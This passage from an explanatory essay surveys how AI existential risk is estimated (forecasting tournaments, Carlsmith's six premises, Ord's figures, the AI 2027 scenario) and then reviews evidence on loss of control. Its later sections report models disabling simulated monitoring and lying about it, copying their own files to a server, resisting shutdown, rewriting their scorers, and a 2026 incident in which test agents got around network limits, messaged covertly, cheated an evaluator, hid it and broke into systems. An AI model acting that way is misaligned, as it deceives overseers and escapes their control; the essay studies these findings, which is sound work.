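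Part of the difference may also come from who took part. About 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people already considered these risks important. The superforecasters had their own bias, because they had earned their reputations on questions where dramatic change is rare. Caplan's record of winning bets against extreme claims had the same weakness, because it also came from such questions.

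Some of the short-range questions have now resolved, and on AI both groups did badly. They had forecast how AI systems would score on three standard tests and when one would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the experts had given the results that occurred a probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* records that superforecasters gave the Olympiad gold, which AI systems reached in July 2025, a 2.3% chance, and experts gave it 8.6%. Their Brier scores on that question are 0.95 and 0.84 respectively, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

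Across all the resolved questions, not just those on AI, neither group was clearly more accurate. The Institute also found no link between people's short-run accuracy and their views about extinction. The misses on AI still weaken the superforecasters' low estimates, because several superforecasters had argued that dangerous systems were a long way off. But the misses don't show that the experts' 3% is correct, since a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that people would keep it under control.

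### Why the two sides disagree

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with a smaller group. It recruited 11 people sceptical of the danger from AI and 11 concerned about it, who spent weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. At the end, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%.

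The organisers were looking for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds. The best one they found was whether independent testers would discover, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. But the participants estimated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Events over the next few years were unlikely to settle the argument, because the main disagreement was not about what AI would do in that time.

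The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer in their forecasts for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would lead to a very bad outcome, such as a collapse in population or widespread misery, and the concerned group gave 40%. Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics expected powerful AI to arrive slowly enough for people to notice trouble and respond, and they thought killing everyone would be very hard. They also started from the view that extraordinary claims need strong evidence. The concerned group thought that creating something more capable than people was itself a reason to expect trouble, and that the burden of proof lay on anyone who called it safe.

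Evidence about one AI model does little to show which of those starting points is better, which helps explain why so much discussion achieved little.

### The panel in 2026

The Institute now repeatedly surveys a standing panel of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), so that changes in opinion don't depend on recruiting new people each time. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts for artificial general intelligence, defined as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, who had given later dates than experts in 2022.

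These dates may well be too late, because the Institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The experts also disagree widely. In 2025, the panel forecast whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance and another quarter gave at most 30%, according to Sarma and colleagues.

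LEAP's questions are easy to misread. Nobody can measure exactly whether AI progress has been "rapid", so the Institute asks experts to predict what share of the panel will later say it was. For 2030, the average expert predicted that 23% of panellists would choose the rapid scenario. The Institute first reported this as if the experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its report after the blogger titotal and others objected, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* describes.

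These are different claims. An expert who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 23% of colleagues to judge it rapid, should answer 23% to the Institute's question, even though the expert's own probability of rapid progress is zero.

### Individual estimates

In September 2026 several well-known researchers gave their own estimates, most of them after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about extinction.

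| Who | Estimate | Event | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic safety researcher | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Within ten years |
| Paul Christiano | "Meaningful risk", no number | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "The very near term" |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | Human extinction | No date given |
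| Neel Nanda | At least 10% | Human extinction | No date given |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Near certainty | Everyone dies | If companies build superhuman AI with present methods |

The first estimate is from Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, and summarises the position of Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development. Christiano, a safety researcher formerly at OpenAI, appears in Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). Irving and Nanda, who have both worked at Google DeepMind, spoke in a series of video interviews that the Czech site SMARTmania describes in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých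 AI laboratoří*.

Averaging these numbers would produce a figure that answers no question at all. To see why, take one imaginary person who thinks there is a 40% chance of superhuman AI within ten years, a 30% chance that people would permanently lose control of it, and a 50% chance that everyone would then die. This person could truthfully give any of four answers:

- 6% for extinction within ten years (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5)
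- 12% for permanent loss of control within ten years (0.4 × 0.3)
- 15% for extinction if companies build superhuman AI (0.3 × 0.5)
- 30% for permanent loss of control if they build it

Four reporters could print these estimates and conclude that experts disagree by a factor of five, even though the estimates all come from one person. The average, about 16%, doesn't match any of that person's beliefs.

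The time limits matter just as much. A 10% chance of extinction in every decade would mean about a 54% chance by 2100, while the median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by then at 3%. Hinton's forecast does not imply a constant risk, since the danger might peak and then pass. But his 10% is far more alarming than the 10% median in the AI Impacts survey, which had no deadline and included disempowerment.

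Several of the estimates are also limits rather than best guesses, and "at least 10%" is compatible with 90%. Hinton said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. He was saying only that 10% is hard to rule out.

### Who answers, and what they gain

The clearest sign of how much selection matters comes from a public event about AI risk at Harvard, where the organisers asked the audience almost the same question that AI Impacts had asked AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. Some of the gap may be because AI had improved in the two years between the polls, and because the Harvard question specified that development would continue unimpeded. But the main reason is probably that people who choose to attend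 an event about AI risk are already worried about it.

The interviews with Irving and Nanda have the same problem, as Palisade Research, the non-profit that made them, admits. It approached people through its own contacts, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Selection can also work in the other direction. AI Impacts surveys people who chose a career in AI, and someone who thought the field was likely to end in disaster may never have joined it.

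Selection also makes it hard to tell whether opinion is changing. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 34% of researchers said that slower progress would make them most optimistic, and another 34% preferred faster progress. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys used different samples and questions, so the comparison doesn't establish that researchers have become more cautious, although they may well have after the summer's incidents. A preference about policy also isn't a forecast.

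Incentives are a problem for every design. Nobody paid the Pew respondents, but many signed their comments, and a memorable line about bogeymen or captivity is more likely to be quoted than a careful one. Delphi panellists and survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong. Employees of AI companies have reasons to play down the danger, because their salaries depend on the business, and possibly reasons to exaggerate it, because danger can make a product sound powerful. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told her interviewers that viewers should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

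Tournament prizes deal with this only on questions that resolve while participants still care about the money. Tournaments can train people to say 2% or 9% instead of "unlikely", but the skill may not extend to very small probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When others gave odds instead, after seeing examples of rare events, the median was about 1 in 15 million.

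## Estimates built from steps and scenarios

Very small probabilities are hard to judge directly, so some researchers break an unlikely outcome into several likelier steps and judge those instead. This method is called decomposition. The researcher gives each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened, then multiplies:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

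The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a traveller estimates a 30% chance that their first flight will be late, a 40% chance of missing the connection if it is, and a 50% chance that no other flight leaves that day. The chance of spending the night at the airport is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. Anyone who disagrees can say which of the three numbers they would change.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known breakdown of an AI takeover into steps is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or hacking, and that also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people. Each step is a premise about what happens by 2070.

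| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
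| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The theoretical case for these premises is mostly the argument from divergent goals. The two figures of 40%, for the third and fifth premises, lower the product most. On the third, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, and he thought only systems with a particular set of incentives would hide their aims from testers. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion is roughly the damage from six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than the permanent defeat of humanity. People will have lost control if the first five premises are true, so his figure for loss of control is 5.4%. The sixth premise is a judgment about how bad that would be.

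In May 2022 he added a note to say that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, without new figures for the separate premises. It doesn't take much to get there. If each factor rises by ten points, with the last capped at 100%, the product is

0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.127

or nearly 13%. If each factor falls by ten points instead, the product is 1.6%. The two answers differ by a factor of eight, yet hardly anyone could explain why a premise about 2070 deserves 40% and not 50%. When Carlsmith tried his own low and high figures, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He admitted that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

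The estimate can also rise without any change of opinion about safety. Companies now compete to build AI systems that plan and act, so the second premise looks nearly settled, though it is debatable whether any current system fully meets the first. If both are true, multiplying the original probabilities for the other four gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95, or about 10%.

### What reviewers and superforecasters concluded

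Twelve people reviewed the report and filled in a form, *Alignment report reviewer questions*. The form invited rough subjective probabilities, on the grounds that even these are better than words like "plausible" or "significant risk". The reviewers' overall estimates ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, then asked a group of them to assess the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith's account of the exercise, gives their final medians from May 2023. The table also includes estimates from two of the reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, and Thorstad, the philosopher who criticised the idea of an intelligence explosion.

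| Premise | Original report | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 77% | 75% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Safe versions much harder | 40% | 58% | 75% | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 30% |
| Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 95% | 0.5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
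| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 44% | 0.00002% |
| Overall figure given | 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.00002% |

The estimates broadly agree on the first premise. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. They expected companies to build hazardous systems and people to contain the damage. Taking the first two premises as true would therefore raise the product of the superforecasters' medians to only about 0.3%. Kokotajlo and Thorstad also nearly agreed on whether powerful systems would be possible, but their overall estimates differ by a factor of about three million.

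Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, at first gave the first premise, that such systems would be possible by 2070, only a 25% chance. By 2024 he was predicting artificial general intelligence between 2027 and 2030, as Sarma and colleagues note.

The superforecasters' overall figure is about five times the product of their medians for the individual steps. Such a gap can arise even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people judge two steps. Ann says 90% and 20%, Ben says 20% and 90%, and Carla says 20% and 20%. Multiplying their own estimates gives them 18%, 18% and 4%, so the median answer is 18%. But the median for each step is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives only 4%.

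Carlsmith lowered his estimate only somewhat in response. He found few of the written arguments persuasive and doubted that skill on short-range questions carries over to 2070. He also saw less reason to defer to forecasters on the last premise, which he regarded as a matter of ethics. These are fair reasons, though anyone who disagrees with a panel could say that its arguments were unpersuasive. In a comment below his post, a participant in the 2022 existential risk tournament warned against assuming that superforecasters had studied the subject in depth, since there had been barely any debate in their own group.

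### How steps can push an estimate down or up

Critics of long chains often cite Nate Silver, an American election forecaster. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but the method was flawed because a candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than people first thought. His chance at the sixth should therefore be well above 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple stage fallacy.

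The error can be large. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each of three bad steps has a 90% chance of happening, and if they aren't, each has a 10% chance. Taken separately, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the three gives 12.5%. The correct answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. Someone who estimated each step assuming the earlier ones had happened would give 50%, 82% and 89%, because each bad step is evidence that control is hard.

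An author can lower an estimate by dividing the same story into more steps, because many people hesitate to go above 90% for anything. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to 35%, and twenty to 12%.

A chain also leaves out every other route to the same outcome. Carlsmith acknowledges that his product is a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without strong incentives, and he would add a percentage point or two for this. Eli Lifland, another reviewer, gave the six premises a joint probability of 30% but put any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35–40%. The chain also excludes a gradual loss of control in which every system follows its instructions.

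The reviewer Nate Soares wanted to reverse the chain and list the steps needed for survival, because he thought many things had to go right. If survival needed five successes, each with an 80% chance, its probability would be 33%, leaving 67% for disaster. Either direction can bias the estimate. Carlsmith points out that using fewer steps can hide some of the conditions an outcome depends on, though using more can exaggerate them, and that some outcomes do need many conditions. He rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5%, but this is a weak check because he was already used to the original version.

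The opposite criticism is that a vivid story makes an outcome seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The typical answers were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension, because relations are suspended in every case where both happen.

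Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. Adding a detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable, but the invasion gave people a reason for the break and made it easier to imagine. The AI researchers who thought catastrophe from losing control of AI was more likely than catastrophe from AI in general seem to have made a similar mistake.

Writing out the steps partly offsets a story's effect on estimates, because it forces people to notice how many things have to happen. But long chains of steps introduce biases of their own. When a forecaster's direct estimate is higher than the product of their step probabilities, as Kokotajlo's was, the story may have raised the direct estimate or the chain may have lowered the product, and we can't tell which from the numbers alone.

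### Ord's estimates across several technologies

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord instead estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years from each of many causes, mostly by direct judgment.

| Cause | Chance in the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| AI whose goals conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made risks | 1 in 30 |
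| Other human-made risks | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All natural disasters, such as asteroids and volcanoes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Any cause | 1 in 6 |

He based his low estimates for natural disasters on how long humanity has survived. He thought a full nuclear war could be the worst event in history and still leave survivors in places such as New Zealand. He found no known mechanism by which climate change was likely to end civilisation for good, but he did not rule out an unknown one.

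He was far more worried about engineered pathogens, because natural selection doesn't favour diseases that kill everybody, but a weapon designer might have reason to make one. Biotechnology was improving quickly and spreading to smaller groups, and even high-security laboratories had let germs escape. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from the Pirbright site in England. He also pointed out that the body supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had four employees and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant.

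In an interview that year, Ord explained his AI estimate in two steps. He saw about a 50% chance of machines more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that people would then fail to stay in charge of their future. Multiplying the two gives 10%. An estimate with two steps leaves less room for the errors of a long chain, but it also gives critics less to examine, because the 20% covers everything that Carlsmith divided into four premises.

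Ord warned that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low, so his range for AI runs from about 3% to 30%. He also assumed that people would respond to the dangers, and would have given higher figures if he had expected them to carry on as before. His total can therefore change because people do more or less than he expected.

The list is most useful for comparing technologies. Someone can reject the 1 in 10 estimate for AI and still learn that Ord thought AI three times as dangerous as engineered pandemics and a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Nanotechnology, which ranked with AI in the Oxford conference survey of 2008, doesn't have its own row. The ranking is one person's, and it doesn't independently confirm Carlsmith's estimate, because Carlsmith had read Ord's book and cites it.

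### Scenarios since Kahn

Herman Kahn began using scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to think about nuclear war, for which there were no past cases to count. He borrowed the word from film-making. A scenario is a hypothetical sequence of events, and Kahn wanted it to show how one event leads to another and where somebody could still choose differently. In *The Year 2000*, he and Wiener described a "surprise-free" future and several variations on it, but admitted that a future without surprises was very unlikely.

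The method's most famous success was at the oil company Shell. In 1972 its planner Pierre Wack showed managers scenarios in which oil-exporting countries restricted supply. When the oil price roughly quadrupled after October 1973, Shell reacted faster than its rivals, by Wack's own account. The managers could prepare for a crisis without knowing its date or probability, by thinking in advance about what they would do.

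Scenarios have done less well as forecasts, and in Mullins's count they succeeded less often than measured trends. The conjunction rule partly explains why. If a story has twenty important events and each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a 12% chance. A scenario is therefore very likely to be wrong in some detail, so readers have to ask how likely the general kind of outcome is, including by paths that nobody wrote down.

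### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is the most detailed recent example. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain has AI systems as good as its best programmers by March 2027. These systems speed up AI research, leading to machines far more capable than people by about the end of the year. The story then splits into two endings. In one, companies race ahead and an AI system kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control, though a small group of people gains enormous power.

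Manuel's *AI 2027*, a post that introduced the scenario to the EA Forum, reproduces the authors' summary of their methods. They drew on trend extrapolation, wargames, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier forecasting successes. Kokotajlo had written a similar piece in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*. The authors wrote the new scenario one period at a time, asking what would follow from the events so far. This made it consistent, but consistency also makes an unlikely story convincing.

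The dates came mainly from two models of when AI would match the best human programmers. One extended the trend in METR's time horizon. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of a research engineering test, then added time for the gaps between that test and real work. A separate forecast estimated how much AI would speed up research after that.

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which appeared on LessWrong in June 2025, objected most strongly to a curve in the first model. The authors gave substantial weight to the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. The next takes 5.4 months, then about 4.9, and so on. The total for an unlimited number of doublings is

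6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

so the horizon becomes infinite after five years, much as the world's population did in von Foerster's formula. The result then hardly depends on how capable AI is today, as these calculated figures show.

| Starting point | Steady six-month doublings | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Ten doublings short of the goal | 5 years | 3.3 years |
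| A billion times further away (about 40 doublings short) | 20 years | 4.9 years |

With the accelerating curve, starting from a system a billion times less capable delays the forecast date by only about 20 months. Since such different starting points give nearly the same date, the date depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. The critique also argued that the forecasters had little evidence for that shape. The objection shows that the date rested much more on their judgment than the computer simulations suggested. It doesn't show that progress will be slow, since AI may well speed up AI research.

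Lifland accepted some of the criticism, and the group later built a new model. Sarma and colleagues report that in late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030. The title was misleading even at publication, because several authors already thought a later date more likely than not.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a version of the new model that relies on coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers' work. The authors are less uncertain about how much uplift would amount to fully automated coding than about which time horizon would. They still expect some acceleration, but it affects the result less. Judgment still plays a large part, because each author also chooses how to weight three ways of setting the model's starting assumptions.

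### How the scenario has compared with events

The authors have also graded their own predictions, which few scenario writers do. Their review of 2025 put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* they raised this estimate to about 70–90%. If the pace stayed in that range, the programmers predicted for March 2027 would arrive between about June 2027 and January 2028.

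The right percentage depends on which measurements they count. A reader who commented on the 2025 grading on the AI Futures Project's blog gave two reasons to distrust good test scores. OpenAI had said that some models had seen answers to a leading coding test, SWE-bench Verified, during training. METR had found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI solutions that passed the test. When METR used the maintainers' judgments instead of the test's, the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from about 50 minutes to about 8. However, METR's interviews suggested that programmers were getting more help from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

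Being within 30% of a detailed forecast after more than a year is a good result, and critics who expected AI to stall would have done worse. But the early part of the story mostly continues trends visible in 2025, and a simple trend line might have done as well. The claims that matter most for control come later in the story, when AI systems pursue their own goals, deceive their makers and become too powerful to stop. Accurate forecasts of coding ability are little evidence for those claims.

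### What these methods can do for planners

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive, not of whether people will lose control of it, but many of their conclusions apply to both. They consider three signals fairly robust: trends in computing power, trends in investment, and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates. They rate specific dates lowest, because no forecast of such AI has yet been proved right or wrong and small changes to a model's assumptions can greatly change the date it predicts.

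One of their examples is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), which estimated the computing power needed to train such an AI by comparison with the brain and evolution. Its median date for such an AI was around 2050, and two years later Cotra moved her own median to around 2040. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of ten or more. According to Sarma and colleagues, nobody outside the original team has systematically reproduced the model. An outsider who rebuilt it could at least catch errors in the code and show which inputs determine the date.

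Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use forecasts to structure scenarios for planning, as military planners do when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. Critics of a detailed scenario also have to say which event they find implausible. Planning this way works well for inexpensive preparations that would help in many futures, such as training staff to test AI systems, but less well for expensive ones. Sarma and colleagues admit that a frightening enough scenario could justify almost any spending on precautions, so planners can't ignore probability altogether.

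They also point out that officials can learn little from a 20% forecast about whether a particular policy would change it. Breaking the forecast into steps can help, even when nobody trusts the total. In Carlsmith's chain, halving the probability of any one step halves the total, whether that step starts at 80% or 40%. Officials could therefore ask which step's probability they can halve most easily. Better testing before release would mainly affect the fourth premise, and plans for shutting down a system that has escaped would mainly affect the fifth. Forecasts can also influence events. Sarma and colleagues warn that predictions of early success attract money and talent, which may bring the predicted technology sooner. A scenario written as a warning could therefore encourage the race it describes.

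## What has been observed in tests and incidents

Forecasts and scenarios mostly concern AI systems that nobody has built yet, but researchers can also study how present systems behave in controlled tests and in incidents. In a test, researchers set up a situation and record what the system does. They can repeat the test, but it may not resemble real life. An incident is unplanned trouble that a system causes in the world. There are few incidents to study, and the company responsible often holds most of the records.

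### How good the laboratory evidence is

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems showed early signs of the capabilities needed to escape human control, but not at levels that would let them escape. In laboratory tests, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated monitoring and then given false answers about it. One model copied files it had been told were its own to a new server. But agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) lost track of long jobs and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. In most tests they failed in basic ways or got caught. Casper and Mindermann repeated the conclusion in August, but their source was the February report.

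Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, asked how far anyone should trust such tests. They chose 19 studies of eight properties that would help an AI system escape control. Three of them separately marked each study on three questions:

- **Construct validity.** Does the test measure the property it claims to measure?
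- **Content validity.** Does it cover the whole property or only a part?
- **External validity.** Would the result hold outside the test?

Each answer was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and a majority vote settled disagreements. If any answer was "insufficient", the study's evidence was rated speculative. If most answers were "proceed with caution", the property was rated weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on what the study had found, and if most were "reasonable", it was rated highly plausible or highly implausible. Some studies covered several properties, so there were 25 assessments.

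| Property | Found evidence for it | Found evidence against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency (planning and acting without help) | 3 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself) | 1 | 1 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal in training) | 1 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
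| Self-preservation (resisting shutdown) | 2 | 0 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (using facts about itself and its setting) | 3 | 3 | Weakly implausible |
| Strategic deception | 6 | 1 | Weakly plausible |

Most of the studies found the behaviour they tested for, but Uuk and colleagues rated them lower because the situations were artificial. In one of the self-preservation studies, 16 models faced staged crises that threatened them with shutdown, and some took harmful steps to prevent it. Causing harm was the only way for a model to keep its goal in the scenario, so the result may show problem-solving or role-play rather than any general resistance to shutdown. In one of the reward-hacking studies, researchers trained models on tasks that were progressively easier to cheat. In under 1% of new tests, the models then rewrote the rule that scored them, which nobody had trained them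 to do. Further training didn't eliminate the behaviour, but few companies would train a model that way.

Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. They stress that this does not mean the risk is low, because they were grading the quality of the evidence, not estimating a probability. The studies covered systems released up to mid-2025, which are now well out of date, and the theoretical arguments concern systems more capable than any of those. Uuk and colleagues add that the most dangerous properties may be impossible to test realistically, because a fully realistic escape test would have to give the system a real chance to escape.

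These points are all fair, but Uuk and colleagues' rules are a little less restrictive than the last one suggests. A study needs only two "reasonable" marks out of three to count as strong evidence, so better-designed laboratory tests alone could be enough for a "highly plausible" rating. One study earned two such marks, and it found evidence against situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which favours striking results, and still found only weak support. They considered how the ratings would change under different marking, and found that every property except strategic deception would lose its "plausible" label if the marking were stricter, while agency and strategic deception would become "highly plausible" if it were more generous.

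### A score for comparing models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine such tests into one number. Their score has three factors, which they adapted from theories of why people commit crimes:

- **Misaligned motive:** how far a model pursues aims that people did not intend.
- **Harm-enabling capability:** how well it can act alone, attack computers or supply dangerous scientific knowledge.
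- **Monitoring evasion:** how well it can avoid or mislead whoever is checking its work.

They measured the factors with 29 sets of tasks and multiplied the factor scores. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.12. Because the scores are multiplied, a model with no misaligned motive gets zero however capable it is. The 13 models they tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These are positions on a scale, so 0.12 is not a 12% probability.

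To check the score, Huang and colleagues ran each model through 400 simulated cases in sealed environments. A case counted as a failure if the model completed a harmful task and a second AI system that reviewed its work afterwards did not detect it. Models with higher scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. When the researchers compared individual scenarios as well as models, the correlation fell to 0.57.

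The figure of 0.84 comes from 13 models, five of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. Even if all 13 were unrelated, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.54 to 0.95. The score and the scenarios also overlap, because both draw on the same list of motives, capabilities and kinds of evasion.

The scenarios were built around a harmful motive and an opportunity to act on it. Nobody knows how often the two occur together in ordinary use, which is a bigger obstacle to using the score as a forecast. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, failed in 32% of the cases. At that rate, it would fail in about three of every 10,000 real tasks if one task in a thousand resembled these scenarios, but in about three of every ten million if one in a million did. Each failure would mean that one harmful task had got past one automatic monitor, and people could still have switched the model off. Huang and colleagues acknowledge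 that they validated the score only in simulations.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often, so more capability did not automatically mean less control. After Huang and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-27B on its weak points and told the monitor what to look for, the model's failure rate fell from 32% to 22%, with little loss of general ability.

The two papers seem to disagree about situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues considered it weakly implausible, whereas Huang and colleagues gave the models they tested an average score of 0.71 out of 1 and called it well established. Newer models explain part of the difference. Another part may be that, as Uuk and colleagues note, a model can recognise a published test because it saw the questions in training. A model that can identify a test may behave better during it than afterwards. However, the models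 Huang and colleagues tested scored only about 0.2 on sabotage and on deliberately hiding their abilities, so recognising a test did not usually lead them to exploit it.

### Whether AI can replace laboratory skill

If Joy was right that knowledge alone is enough, a novice with a good enough source of instructions should succeed in a laboratory. In February 2026, the research group Active Site published the first large randomised trial of this idea, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The trial divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one with internet access only and the other with leading AI models as well. Both groups attempted practical tasks that together resembled the work needed to produce a virus.

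About 5% of the AI group completed the main series of tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the other group. The difference, roughly four people against five, is too small to be meaningful. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group. Across the tasks, Active Site estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error ran from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

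The failures in both groups are the strongest evidence against Joy's claim. Everyone had access to more written knowledge than Joy could have found in 2000, and more than nine in ten still could not do the work. This fits the experience of Aum Shinrikyo. The trial is less reassuring about the next few years, because it used models from mid-2025 and no comparable trial has tested the much stronger models of 2026. It also tested only people doing the work themselves, and a laboratory robot or a hired technician could supply some of the skill they lacked.

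### AI agents that reached real systems

The most serious AI incident so far began in OpenAI's tests. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* covers events from May to July 2026 and comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. Agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests, with no person directing their individual steps, got around network restrictions, communicated between runs meant to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

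Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and one that OpenAI had not released, and reports that the test was deliberately run without guardrails. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a software tool that nobody had meant them to use for communication. METR investigated independently and found in August that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, whereas press reports said they were looking for the answers.

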